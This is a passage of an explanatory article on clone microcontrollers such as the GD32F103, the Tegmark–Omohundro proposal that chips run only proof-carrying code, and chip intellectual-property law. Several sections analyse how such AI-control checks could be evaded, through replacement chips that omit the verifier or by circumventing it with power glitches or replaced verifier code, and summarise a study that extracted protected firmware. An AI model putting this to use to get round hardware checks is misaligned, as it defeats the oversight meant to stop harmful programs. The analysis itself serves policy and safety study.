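# Pin-compatible clone microcontrollers and lawful substitutes for chips that must check proofs

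## Drop-in replacement chips and the proposal that chips check proofs

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, memory and circuits for input and output. It runs one fixed program, called firmware, inside a device such as a washing machine, a battery charger or a drone. The device's manufacturer usually writes the firmware into the chip at the factory, and most owners never learn that it exists.

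For many popular microcontrollers, another company makes a chip that fits the same place on the circuit board. Plenty of these replacements are legitimate products that the other company designed and sells under its own name without infringing anyone's rights. Buyers like them because they cost less or because the original is out of stock.

Replacement chips complicate plans to have hardware enforce a rule. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful chips should run only programs that carry a mathematical proof of safety. A replacement could perform all the other functions of such a chip without checking for the proof. It would not be a counterfeit, so the law against counterfeits would not apply to it.

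### What has to match

A pin-compatible chip has the same package (the plastic case and its metal pins) as the original and the same function on each pin. This means it can be soldered in place, but it doesn't guarantee that the board will work, because the chips may have different electrical limits. For example, every 7405, part of the old 7400 series of simple logic chips, has six inverters on the same pins, but manufacturers have made it with several different processes, and the versions tolerate different supply voltages. Electrical limits also include how much current a pin can deliver and how much heat the chip can withstand.

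A drop-in replacement must also run the original chip's firmware unchanged. Firmware controls the hardware by writing numbers to registers, which are storage locations with fixed addresses. Writing a 1 to a particular bit might switch on a motor, for example, and if the replacement has that register at a different address, the motor stays off. The registers must also start with the same values. A single pin can often serve as a digital output or an analog input, with an internal switch selecting between them. Firmware that relies on the original's default setting will misbehave on a chip that powers up with the switch the other way. The processor must also execute the same instructions, but this is often easier to achieve because many chip companies license the same processor designs from the British firm Arm.

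Timing differences are the hardest to track down. Firmware often waits by counting, for instance by running an empty loop a thousand times before it reads a sensor. A faster chip finishes the loop early and reads the sensor before the value is ready. The board may then work on the bench but fail occasionally in the field.

A drop-in replacement matches the original chip closely enough at all these levels to run its firmware with little or no change. A well-known attempt is GigaDevice's GD32 family, which includes replacements for a popular STMicroelectronics part. Engineers find the remaining differences by running the old firmware on the new chip and seeing what fails.

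### Counterfeit, second source, reimplementation

A counterfeit is a chip sold under a false name or marking. The seller may print a famous logo on a cheap part, or sand the marking off a used chip and print a better one. The chip itself may work perfectly well.

A licensed second source makes a chip with the original designer's permission. Buyers press for such licenses because trouble at a sole supplier would stop their production lines. Intel, for example, licensed its competitor AMD to make the 8086 processor.

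An independent reimplementation needs no cooperation from the original designer. Engineers read the public documentation, measure how the original chip behaves and design their own circuits that behave the same way. If they infringe no rights and their company sells the chip under its own name, it is a lawful equivalent.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. When Intel refused to hand over the masks (the templates that pattern a chip's layers) for its later 386 processor, AMD reverse-engineered the chip. AMD still used Intel's microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, and Intel argued that AMD's license did not cover selling products that contained it. The courts eventually sided with AMD.

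These labels describe where a chip came from, not whether it performs a particular check. A licensed second-source chip could omit a check that a counterfeit performs.

### Programs that carry their own proof

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, the founder of Beneficial AI Research, assume that AI systems will become better than any human at breaking into computers and manipulating people, and that some will be hostile or controlled by hostile people. Testing can reveal problems in a system but can't prove there are none. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, so they would let untrusted AI write the programs and the proofs but give it no control over the proof-checker.

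They use *proof-carrying code* to mean software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification, and *provably compliant hardware* to mean hardware that provably meets its own specification. Their examples of such hardware include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. They want a global industry standard for provably compliant hardware, with specifications that grow stricter as the risk grows. The standard would cover nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind both.

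They base their policy proposal on drug regulation. Just as a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it markets a drug, a developer would have to show that a potentially harmful AI system meets agreed safety standards before deploying it. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require all providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that it runs no code without a proof of compliance. In explaining how the scheme would stop a bioterrorist, they add that chip plants "would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks".

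This plan relies on physics to constrain programs and on law to constrain the companies that choose which chips to build. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a program on compliant hardware physically cannot break the rules, so enforcement at that level doesn't depend on anyone fearing a court. But a company can still physically build a GPU that runs whatever it is given, and only the fear of a court would deter it.

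### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can check a proof by confirming that each step obeys the rules. Finding a proof means searching among all the strings that might be one, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in machine-checkable form. One Metamath verifier is about 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check proofs across essentially all of mainstream mathematics.

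They also explain why they expect AI to get good at searching for proofs. If a proof of length $2n$ splits into two halves that a prover can find separately, the search covers about $2^n + 2^n$ candidates instead of $2^{2n}$. With $n = 20$, that is about two million instead of about a trillion.

The application to programs is older than the current interest in AI safety. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to accept small programs from untrusted users and run them in its kernel, the privileged core where a stray memory access can bring down the whole machine. In their scheme the operating system first publishes a safety policy. One of their examples is a table in which each entry has a tag, at the address held in register $r_0$, and a data word eight bytes further on. A user's program may read both words of its own entry,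 but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Leaving out a clause about the size of numbers, the policy looks like this:

$$\mathrm{rd}(r_0) \wedge \mathrm{rd}(r_0 + 8) \wedge \big(\mathrm{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{wr}(r_0 + 8)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{rd}$ means "safe to read" and $\mathrm{wr}$ means "safe to write". A fixed procedure works backward through the user's program, instruction by instruction, and produces one logical formula. If the formula is true, no instruction in the program can break the policy. The user must prove the formula and attach the proof to the program. The operating system recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the proof matches. If someone altered the code on the way, the formula will normally change and the old proof will fail, and an altered program can pass only if it is still safe.

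In their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters (programs that pick out network traffic) in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time. Each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once, after which the filter ran at full speed. Necula describes the same division of labor in *Proof-Carrying Code*, where the producer does the hard proving ahead of time and the consumer checks the proof once, then can run the program many times without further checks. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this to answer the worry about speed, since an operating system could keep a record of which proofs it has already checked.

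The 1996 policy concerned memory access in short programs without loops, a much simpler property than "this AI system will not help anyone build a weapon". Tegmark and Omohundro concede that nobody yet knows how to specify goals such as "don't harm humans", but argue that simpler properties, especially in cybersecurity, are still worth proving. They also conceded in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code at the scale they needed, though there has been progress since. *LARK* (2026) describes a system in which language models write GPU programs and the proof assistant Lean checks that each one computes what its specification requires. Anyone can recheck the exported proof without the system that produced it.

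Such a proof still rests on assumptions, which the exported file lists. One is that the mathematical model of the GPU matches the physical GPU, but the model treats arithmetic as exact, for example, while a real chip rounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a broader framework that grew out of the same line of work, defines a system as guaranteed safe only relative to a specification and a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The guarantee can therefore fail because an assumption is false, even if the 300-line checker is correct.

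### Hardware outside the standard

Tegmark and Omohundro give no figure for "sufficiently powerful", and they do not discuss manufacturers that stay outside the global standard, countries that decline to adopt it, or GPUs that people already own. They observe that, with present infrastructure, people with bad intentions can run open-source models on any hardware they can get. Under their remedy, such a person could do nothing that violates the specification of the hardware the model "must run on". This holds only if the model has to run on compliant hardware, which it does not if other hardware is for sale.

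The paper comes closest to addressing chips made outside the standard in a remark about physical security. It lists "rogue GPU creation" among the things that compliant hardware would prevent, and it includes the machines that make GPUs among the sensitive devices that need protection. On this reading, the chip plant would contain its own check and would not manufacture a GPU without one. That moves the problem from the chip to the factory, which may be progress, because far fewer companies can build an advanced chip plant than can design a chip. But the maker of the factory's equipment could also leave out the check, and the paper offers no more of an answer for plants outside the standard than for chips outside it.

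Later writing by the same people is more open about the difficulty. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro hope for a future in which "GPU hardware is changed to only execute constrained models", but they expect replacing today's insecure hardware to be a much larger project than replacing its software. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro accepts that people with free access to untracked GPUs will be able to run and modify whatever models they like. He puts more weight on checking what an AI system does than on checking the chip it runs on. A drone, bank or cloud service would require a proof before acting on an AI system's request, even if the request came from untrusted hardware in an untrusted country. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, attaching a short certificate to an agent's proposed action without restricting how anyone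 builds the agent.

This is an improvement, since an unchecked GPU matters less when its output has to pass a check before it can have any effect. But replacement chips are still a problem because, as Omohundro notes, the hardware that checks the results must itself be secure. In a drone, that hardware may well be a microcontroller, and microcontrollers are the chips that are easiest to find replacements for.

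### Chip A and chip B

Suppose a regulator has certified that chip A checks proofs. Chip A accepts a program with a proof and runs the program only if its verifier finds the proof valid. Another company sells chip B under its own brand, with the same pins, registers, timing and instructions but no verifier. When someone loads a program with a proof attached, chip B skips the proof and runs the program.

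Write $p$ for the program, $c$ for the proof, $x$ for the input and $V$ for the verifier, which gives 1 for a valid proof. Then

$$A(p, c, x) = \begin{cases} B(p, x) & \text{if } V(p, c) = 1 \\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every program that A accepts therefore also runs on B and gives the same results. The verifier only stops programs and doesn't affect the results of those that pass. Necula and Lee relied on the same fact. They defined safety using an imaginary version of the Alpha processor that halts at any forbidden memory access, a feature the real Alpha lacked. A program with a valid proof never triggers the halt, so it behaves identically on both.

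Security researchers treat this invisibility as a virtue. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) sets out the standard definition of enforcement for monitors that watch a program as it runs. *Soundness* requires that everything the monitor lets through obeys the policy. *Transparency* requires that the monitor leave the behavior of a program that already obeys the policy unchanged. If a proof check were perfectly transparent, law-abiding users would not notice whether it was present or absent.

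If B lacked one of A's timers, firmware that used the timer would fail, and an engineer would find out within the hour. Running the old firmware on the new chip is therefore a good test for missing functions, but it cannot detect whether B accepts something A would refuse.

Apple shipped a flaw of this type by accident. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website signs part of the exchange to show that it holds the private key for its certificate. In February 2014 Apple fixed code that was supposed to verify this signature. A duplicated "goto fail" line made the program skip the last step of the verification and still return "success", so the check could never fail. Legitimate websites still worked normally. Langley (2014), in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug*, built a test site that presented the right certificates but signed with the wrong key, so any browser that loaded the page had the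 bug. He thought a test case could have caught the mistake earlier, but it would have required writing a separate program to produce invalid connections.

The equivalent test for B is to load a program with no proof and see whether it runs. B's owner doesn't need to do this, since the data sheet may openly state that the chip has no verifier. The result matters to a regulator, a customer renting the machine over a network or another government, but they may see only the machine's output. They would need access to the chip or some form of attestation, which is a signed message from the chip that identifies it and what it is running to another machine.

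B also runs programs that A refuses. Many of these are harmless, since almost all existing software comes with no proof. Today's large AI models are a harder case, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect that neural networks will generally be too messy to verify and that powerful proof-carrying programs will not be neural networks. Whether a proof is possible depends heavily on the specification. It is feasible to prove that a neural network's code stays within its own memory, but nobody can write "never gives dangerous advice" as a formula, let alone prove it.

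Some safe programs would stay locked out however hard people worked on proofs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. More generally, he proves that any sound set of checkable rules $n$ bits long leaves out some safe program of roughly $n$ bits. This is a worst-case theorem about programs with no limit on running time, and his simulations on 2.2 million random programs indicate that contrived programs cause the problem and typical ones seldom do. Programmers can also write software in a style that makes proofs easy, so the theorem is a weak objection to chip A. The lack of proofs for ordinary software matters more commercially, because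 it means that B would have plenty of honest customers.

### Omission and circumvention

Someone who wants to run an unproved program can either buy chip A and defeat its verifier or buy chip B, which never had one. Defeating the verifier, perhaps by disturbing the power supply during the check or replacing the verifier's code, is *circumvention*, which means disabling or defeating a check that a device has. Chip B is a case of *omission*, which means that the manufacturer built the device without the check.

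Nearly all the hardware security in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is meant to prevent circumvention. They call for tamperproof chips, sensors that detect heat, radiation or electric fields, and circuits that erase cryptographic keys when an attack begins. They would also like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. These measures make A harder to subvert but don't change B, which has no verifier to attack. Better protection for A might even send more buyers to B.

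Legal wording can have the same gap. A statute that forbids disabling a proof check covers an owner who tampers with A, but not the company that designs B or the customer who buys it. If the company printed A's name on B, it would be selling a counterfeit, and trademark and fraud law would apply. If it sells B under its own name, it has not deceived anyone or broken into anything. The duty that Tegmark and Omohundro would place on hardware providers could cover chips that omit the check, since it falls on whoever supplies the chip, but it binds only suppliers within some government's reach whose chips count as sufficiently powerful.

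## GD32 and the other replacements for the STM32F103

STMicroelectronics (ST), a European chip company, makes the STM32F103, a general-purpose microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M3 processor that runs at up to 72 MHz. Other companies have sold compatible chips under at least ten names, including APM32, CKS32, HK32 and CH32. The best known is the GD32F103 from GigaDevice, a company in Beijing.

### How the replacements reached buyers

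GigaDevice began as a memory company in 2005 and moved into microcontrollers about six years later, according to its *Application Proof*, a draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Olimex, a Bulgarian company that makes circuit boards for engineers, at first took the GD32 for an STM32 clone. According to CNX Software's *GigaDevice GD32 is a Faster, Software and Pin-to-pin STM32 Compatible Cortex M3*, GigaDevice wrote to Olimex to explain that the chip was its own implementation and that it owned the GD32 trademark, and Olimex then fitted a GD32F103 to one of its own STM32F103 boards. The board passed all its functional tests without modification, using the same development tools and code.

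GigaDevice wrote to a customer to assert its own trademark, which a counterfeiter would be unlikely to do. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (Obermaier, Schink and Moczek, 2020), a study of how well such chips protect the firmware inside them, reports that GigaDevice also advertised the substitution in person. At an electronics exhibition in Germany, one of its representatives approached a group of security researchers and asked whether they used any STM32 products that GigaDevice could replace.

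Later entrants offered more speed. The Air32F103 runs at up to three times the original's clock speed, and CNX Software's *Air32F103 is a clone of STM32F103 clocked at up to 216 MHz* (2022) calls it "yet another clone". Artery, another chip company, publishes a guide, *Migrating from SXX32F103 to AT32F413* (2022), which describes the hardware and software changes needed to adopt its chip but doesn't name the maker of the "SXX32F103".

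Buyers first chose these replacements mainly for their price, and during the 2021 chip shortage for their availability too. Stm32World Wiki's *Green Pill (GD32F103 variant)* describes a board builder who found the GD32 listed at $6 when the genuine part cost $26 and was almost impossible to get. The builder kept the board design and changed only the chip. By then the GD32 was getting scarce too, because so many other buyers had switched.

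A developer using SimpleFOC, an open-source motor control program, expected no relief from the chip shortage until 2023 and designed a board around the GD32F103. In a forum post, *GigaDevice GD32F103 SimpleFOC compatibility*, the developer reports that the chip ran firmware built for the ST chip, that ST's programming tool identified it as an ST chip, and that it cost a third as much. The developer also warns that the GD32's faster memory could disrupt timing and that only extensive testing would reveal such quirks.

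Some manufacturers have built the GD32 into finished products. The Anycubic Vyper, a 3D printer, contains a GD32F103, and developers build its firmware using the software definition for the STM32F103, according to the *GD32F103 MCU* page of the printer's documentation. Few owners would have reason to know who made the chip.

Predictable Designs' *STM32 vs GD32 vs CH32*, a guide for hardware companies, advises that saving a dollar per board doesn't justify a risky switch to another chip at 1,000 units a year. At 100,000 units, the savings can be large if the cheaper chip doesn't add too much to testing and support costs. The guide also suggests preparing for a switch, for example with a board layout that accepts either of two chips.

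### Where the GD32F103 differs from the original

In the common packages, the GD32F103 has the same functions on the same pins as the STM32F103, and most of its registers match. The two chips differ mostly in electrical limits, memory and the more complicated built-in circuits.

The best-known difference is clock speed. GigaDevice's *GD32F103* product page gives a maximum of 108 MHz, compared with 72 MHz for the original. Firmware written for the original normally sets the clock to 72 MHz or less, so it must be changed to use the extra speed. Once changed, it may no longer work on the original. On the hobbyist site smdprutser.nl, a reader who needed a related GigaDevice chip for a toy quadcopter said no ST part would work because the open-source flight firmware needed 108 MHz.

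The survey of replacement chips on blaatschaap.be, an engineer's personal site, calls the GD32F103 "not 100%" a drop-in replacement because it needs at least 2.6 volts, while the ST chip works down to 2.0. A battery-powered device could therefore stop working earlier with the GD32, even if it passed every test with a fresh battery.

The most troublesome difference is in the flash memory, which holds the firmware when the power is off. Flash is slower than the processor, so STM32 firmware sets a number of *wait states*, which are clock cycles in which the processor waits for the memory. The GD32F103 keeps its flash on a separate piece of silicon and appears to copy the firmware into faster memory when it starts, so it doesn't need to wait. In timing tests by blaatschaap.be, the GD32 and five other replacements ignored the wait-state setting, while the APM32 and MM32 implemented it, as the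 original does.

The effect on a delay loop is easy to calculate. If a loop runs $n$ times, each pass takes $c$ clock cycles, and the clock runs at $f$ cycles per second, the delay is

$$t = \frac{n\,c}{f}$$

Suppose a delay loop of 12,000 passes takes six cycles per pass on the original at 72 MHz, for a total of one millisecond. If the replacement needs only four cycles per pass, the delay drops to 0.67 milliseconds at the same clock speed and 0.44 milliseconds at 108 MHz. Firmware that measures time with one of the chip's timers avoids this problem, since a timer counts clock pulses however fast the program runs.

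The same memory design can make other operations slower. *Status Update* (Niibe, 2018), a message on a GnuPG mailing list, quotes a developer who tried a GD32 and found that the first 32 kilobytes of flash read without delay but that writing and erasing took much longer than on the STM32. This might make a device miss a deadline if it saves data to flash while it works, but would not affect one that only reads its firmware.

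Replacements can also differ from the STM32F103 in their communication circuits. When the engineer behind blaatschaap.be ran the same test of I²C, a two-wire connection for sensors and other small components, it worked on the APM32, CS32 and CH32 but failed on the GD32 and HK32. The engineer suspected that the wiring was partly responsible, since the test boards together may have broken the I²C electrical rules, but the other three chips tolerated it. Firmware may also contain workarounds for the STM32F103's well-known I²C bugs, so a replacement that fixed them could still behave differently from what the firmware was written for.

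Other GD32 chips are also only partly compatible with the STM32 chips they replace. Stm32World Wiki's *Stm32Dev* page describes a batch of boards made from the same design files as an earlier batch, but with a GD32F405 in place of an STM32F405. The timers ran at exactly the expected rate, and a program that generated two audio tones worked. However, the chip never appeared as a device that could accept new firmware over USB, and GigaDevice's documents were unclear about whether it should. Predictable Designs also lists USB among the common problem areas, along with the analog-to-digital converter and the internal clock source, and considers timers the most compatible part.

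Software can use such differences to identify the chip it is running on. The STM32 and GD32 both contain a code for their manufacturer, but the APM32 and CH32 contain only a code for the Arm Cortex-M3. To tell those two apart, blaatschaap.be used circuits that the STM32 lacks. The APM32 has an extra arithmetic unit, and the CH32 has a second USB controller. Each has a register bit that switches it on, and on the STM32 that bit always stays 0. If a program writes a 1 to the bit and the 1 remains, the chip has the extra circuit.

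This works because the companies weren't trying to hide the differences. It is much weaker than a signed attestation, because a manufacturer that wanted to pass the check could copy the expected values. ST has also added checks for compatible chips to its software, which a later section covers.

### Inside six of the chips

A buyer can't tell from the outside whether a replacement is an independent design or a copy of ST's layout. Obermaier and colleagues investigated this with six chips from four manufacturers, all on open sale in 2020: the STM32F103 itself, the APM32F103 from Apex Microelectronics, the CKS32F103 from China Key System, and three GigaDevice chips. One GigaDevice chip, the GD32F130, has no direct ST counterpart and looked to them like a refined GD32F103 with extra security features. Another, the GD32VF103, uses the RISC-V instruction set instead of Arm's.

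Obermaier and colleagues first compared the bootloaders, the small programs that manufacturers build into chips so that customers can load their own firmware. The bootloaders in the APM32, CKS32 and STM32 were more than 97% identical byte for byte. Their instructions were the same, and only a few constants, such as serial numbers, differed. The researchers concluded that someone had copied ST's program into the other two chips. GigaDevice's bootloaders did a similar job but showed no significant resemblance to ST's code. Separate tests by blaatschaap.be also found ST's bootloader in the APM32 and in a CS32 chip.

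The processors, however, suggest that the APM32 and CKS32 are not straight copies of ST's layout. Arm has issued several revisions of the Cortex-M3, and a register in each chip gives the revision number. It was 1 in the original and 2 in all four Arm-based replacements, whereas a straight copy would have had the older processor. Since the register could hold a false number, Obermaier and colleagues also checked the chips' behavior. The chips marked as revision 2 lacked a known bug in which a counter keeps running while the processor sleeps, and one register had two extra usable bits, as Arm's manual for the newer revision specifies.

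The replacements could still have been one design sold under several names, so the researchers heated the chips on a hot plate, dissolved the packages with sulfuric acid and looked at the pieces of silicon inside, called *dies*. The dies had different layouts and sizes. Each GigaDevice package contained two, a small one for the flash and a larger one for everything else, which is unusual in a microcontroller.

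| Chip | Processor | Bootloader | Silicon (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F103 | Cortex-M3, revision 1 | ST's | one die, 3.3 × 3.3 |
| APM32F103 | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | over 97% identical to ST's | one die, 3.0 × 2.6 |
| CKS32F103 | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | over 97% identical to ST's | one die, 2.7 × 2.6 |
| GD32F103 | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | GigaDevice's own | two dies, 3.0 × 3.0 and 1.5 × 1.0 |
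| GD32F130 | Cortex-M3, revision 2 | GigaDevice's own | two dies, 2.4 × 2.3 and 1.5 × 1.0 |
| GD32VF103 | RISC-V | GigaDevice's own | two dies, 3.1 × 3.2 and 1.5 × 0.8 |

Obermaier and colleagues concluded that every replacement was a separate reimplementation and probably did not rely on stolen design data, so the GD32F103 is a good example of an independently designed substitute. The APM32 and CKS32 are harder to classify because their bootloaders were copied, even though their circuits were designed independently. Whether that copying was lawful depends on copyright rules covered in the next section.

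### The same chip as product and as counterfeit

While buying chips for their study, Obermaier and colleagues noticed that some sellers were offering the STM32F103 far below its usual price, so they ordered a batch. The chips had ST part numbers on them, but when the researchers connected a debugger (a tool for loading and inspecting programs on a chip), it displayed a warning that the chip's identification code began with a 2 instead of a genuine part's 1. When they tilted the chip under strong light, they saw a faint second marking that exactly matched that of a real CKS32F103. Someone had relabeled China Key System's chips as ST's.

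The same design was therefore on sale both under its own name and as a counterfeit. A correctly labeled CKS32 and a relabeled one have the same circuits and security flaws and run the same programs. If the CKS32 lacked a safety check that a rule required, seizing every relabeled chip would still leave correctly labeled chips without the check on the market.

The relabeled batch also suggests how counterfeits reach buyers who never wanted a replacement. Predictable Designs warns that when GigaDevice or WCH (which makes the CH32) runs short of stock, product developers may turn to the Shenzhen spot market or to brokers they haven't vetted, and may end up with counterfeits or mixed batches, so they could receive a different chip from the one they tested and approved.

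### Protection that ordinary use never tests

The main purpose of the study was to test the setting on chips like the STM32F103 that blocks a debugger from reading the stored firmware. Companies switch it on before shipping a product so that competitors can't copy firmware that took years to write.

All six chips had this basic protection, and with it turned on, a simple attempt to read the firmware failed on every one. Obermaier and colleagues still extracted the complete firmware from all six, including the ST original, using cheap equipment and no specialized laboratory. Only the GD32F130 among the six offered a stricter level of protection, and they defeated that too.

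No single weakness affected all six chips. The replacements lacked some of the original's flaws but had others of their own, and a few flaws appeared in chips from more than one manufacturer. So an independent design can be better or worse than the original at a function its makers had to work out for themselves. ST's original chip also failed, so it isn't a safe benchmark either.

Because the weaknesses were in the hardware, the researchers expected that reliable fixes would need new versions of the chips and that firmware updates would probably not be enough. They reported the details to all four manufacturers more than 90 days before publishing. They thought a security review or penetration test before mass production could easily have caught most of the problems, and suspected that the cause was the companies' priorities more than any technical difficulty.

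Such flaws can easily survive in a popular product. Predictable Designs gives a sensible list of things to test before adopting a replacement, including analog accuracy, clock drift, USB, power use during sleep, and how the chip programs and erases its flash. Products depend on all of these in normal operation, but the list does not include trying to break the firmware protection. A washing machine works equally well whether or not a competitor can read its firmware, so weak protection produces no customer complaints.

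Companies that buy these chips have a direct interest in firmware protection, because they lose money if a rival copies their code. The kind of proof check that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would protect other people from the chip's owner or from the program the owner runs. Many buyers would gain nothing directly from a working verifier, and some would prefer a broken one. If buyers overlooked weak protection that they wanted, there is little reason to expect them to find and report a missing check that they didn't want.

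The results also bear on how a regulator might test for a proof check. All six chips blocked a simple attempt to read their firmware, which corresponds to trying to load a program without a proof. An inspector who ran only that test would have approved all six, even though cheap equipment could defeat their protection. Distinguishing a strong check from a weak one requires attacking it, and a pass shows only that those particular attacks failed. Obermaier and colleagues likewise warn readers not to assume that a chip is immune to a flaw just because they hadn't demonstrated it there.

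However, the attacks were inexpensive. The researchers found some of the flaws within a few hours and without internal design documents. A regulator could afford to buy chips on the open market and pay people to attack them, which would catch many careless designs. This testing would help less with a manufacturer that openly sold a chip without the check, since there would be nothing to discover.

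These findings describe chips on sale in 2020. Manufacturers can revise a chip's silicon without changing its part number, as Predictable Designs notes, so a GD32F103 or STM32F103 bought today may have different weaknesses. GigaDevice has since advertised "comprehensive security functions" in one newer line and "strong security" in another, but those are the company's own descriptions of different products. The compatibility tests on blaatschaap.be covered timing, communication and identification but included no attempts to defeat the firmware protection, so they don't show whether the weaknesses have changed.

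### GigaDevice in 2026

GigaDevice still sells the GD32F103. The company lists 35 versions, with up to 3,072 kilobytes of flash, and was still updating the supporting documents in November 2026. Arm Keil's *GD32F103R8*, an entry on Arm's software-tools site, lists the chip under GigaDevice's name at 108 MHz. Engineers can therefore set up their tools for the GD32F103 itself, without treating it as an STM32.

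GigaDevice says that by 2025 it had 63 series of microcontrollers and more than 700 individual products. It was the first company to mass-produce a general-purpose 32-bit RISC-V microcontroller. CNX Software's *GigaDevice Releases GD32V RISC-V MCU and Development Boards* describes that family, which includes the GD32VF103 from the 2020 study. Despite the F103 in its name, the GD32VF103 is not a drop-in replacement for an STM32F103, because Arm firmware can't run on it without recompilation. RISC-V is an open standard, so GigaDevice can use it without a license from Arm.

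The GD32H7 is at the faster end of the range. GigaDevice (2023) launched it in 27 versions as its first family with Arm's more powerful Cortex-M7 processor. Maritex's *GigaDevice Launches the GD32H7 Arm® Cortex®-M7* gives its top speed as 600 MHz, more than eight times that of the STM32F103. In November 2026, GigaDevice announced a new generation for industrial use (GigaDevice, 2026). On December 4, it added the GD32H727 for robot joints and machines that coordinate several motors (Yicai, *兆易创新GD32H727系列正式发布*, 2026). GigaDevice's naming still follows that of ST, which has an STM32H7 line.

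GigaDevice's share of the world market remains small. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which ranked the company seventh among makers of general-purpose 32-bit microcontrollers in 2025, with about 1.7% of the market. An earlier ranking by another research firm, Frost & Sullivan, put it eighth worldwide and first in mainland China by 2024 sales. The two firms may have counted different products, so the difference doesn't prove that GigaDevice moved up. But its microcontroller revenue rose 49% year over year in the first half of 2026, and it has shipped more than 10 million microcontrollers for cars.

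In the late summer of 2026 GigaDevice joined the Zephyr Project, which develops a free operating system for small devices. The Linux Foundation's *Zephyr Project Welcomes Seven New Silver Members* lists it alongside companies such as Siemens and Canonical. This matters for substitution because an operating system can hide many differences between chips. When a program uses Zephyr to switch on a pin, chip-specific code sets the right registers. A manufacturer whose chip Zephyr supports can therefore win over an ST customer without copying ST's registers, though the customer must still rebuild and test the firmware and may need a new board.

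"Clone" fairly describes what the GD32F103 was built to do, but it is misleading about the circuits inside, as the opened packages showed. It also poorly describes GigaDevice, which has hundreds of products and, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, 1,154 patents. A rule banning clones or unauthorized copies might therefore cover a chip with ST's bootloader in it but would probably miss the GD32H7, while a rule about what a chip must do would apply to all of these chips equally.

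GigaDevice designs its chips and pays outside factories to make, package and test them, so a government with authority over those factories could influence which designs they accept. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest putting checks in the chip plant, which would reach a company like GigaDevice if every plant willing to take its orders had these checks.

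## When the law allows a compatible chip

Several laws determine whether a company may sell a replacement for someone else's chip. In the United States, patents cover inventions, copyright covers programs, trademarks cover names, and a separate right created in 1984 covers the layout of a chip's layers. The maker of a compatible chip must avoid infringing any of these rights and may also need a license for its processor.

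### The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act

Before 1984, US law gave chip designers little protection against someone who photographed a chip and manufactured an identical one. The Copyright Office refused to register the patterns on chips because it found nothing artistic in them apart from their function. Many layouts did not qualify for patents either, because they were skilled arrangements of known parts rather than inventions. Industry representatives told Congress that someone could copy a design in three to five months for $100,000, when the original had cost more than $1 million.

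Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, now a chapter of the copyright code, published by the U.S. Copyright Office as *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*. The Act protects a *mask work*, which it defines as a series of related images representing the three-dimensional pattern of material in a chip's layers. Two chips with the same circuit diagram can have different mask works if their designers put the transistors in different places.

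The owner of a mask work has the exclusive right to reproduce it and to import or distribute chips that contain it. Importing a finished product with the chip inside counts as importing the chip. The right lasts until the end of the tenth calendar year after it begins, but lapses early if the owner doesn't apply to register the layout within two years of first selling the chip. An owner who wins in court can recover its losses and the infringer's profits, and the court can order the chips destroyed.

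The Act does not protect commonplace layouts, or any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" embodied in a layout. Section 906 adds a defense for reverse engineering. A rival may copy the entire layout to study it, and may use what it learns in an "original mask work" that it sells. *17 U.S.C. § 906* still had this wording in March 2026.

A competitor can therefore dissolve a chip's package, photograph every layer, work out the circuit and sell a new chip that does the same job, as long as it draws its own layout. Congress intended to allow this. Industry representatives had testified that reverse engineering was accepted practice and led to improved chips with "form, fit, and function" compatibility, according to the Federal Circuit's *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc.* (1992), the first appeals ruling on the Act.

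### Brooktree v. AMD

Brooktree made color palette chips, which convert stored numbers into the colors on a computer screen. It said that one of its chips replaced a set of 36 AMD chips. More than 6,000 copies of a ten-transistor memory cell took up about 80% of the chip's area. AMD began designing a competing chip in January 1986, and Brooktree later sued AMD for copying the cell.

AMD's designer, William Plants, started with ordinary reverse engineering. He opened a Brooktree chip, had it photographed and wrote a report on it. But he counted eight transistors in each cell instead of ten, and he spent six months trying and failing to make an eight-transistor cell work. His supervisors suggested that he look at the Brooktree chip again. He looked again in early 1987, switched to ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement and, as he admitted, solved the problem in a week. Plants testified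 that a job candidate had given him the idea of using ten. The candidate did not testify, and an AMD witness said he was dead.

AMD argued that its chip was a product of reverse engineering. It had records of two and a half years of work costing more than $3 million, and it pointed out that duplicating the layout would have taken months. Congress had expected such records to distinguish honest engineers from pirates, and the trial judge told the jury to give them "great weight". AMD also argued that it couldn't have infringed because it hadn't copied the other 20% of the chip.

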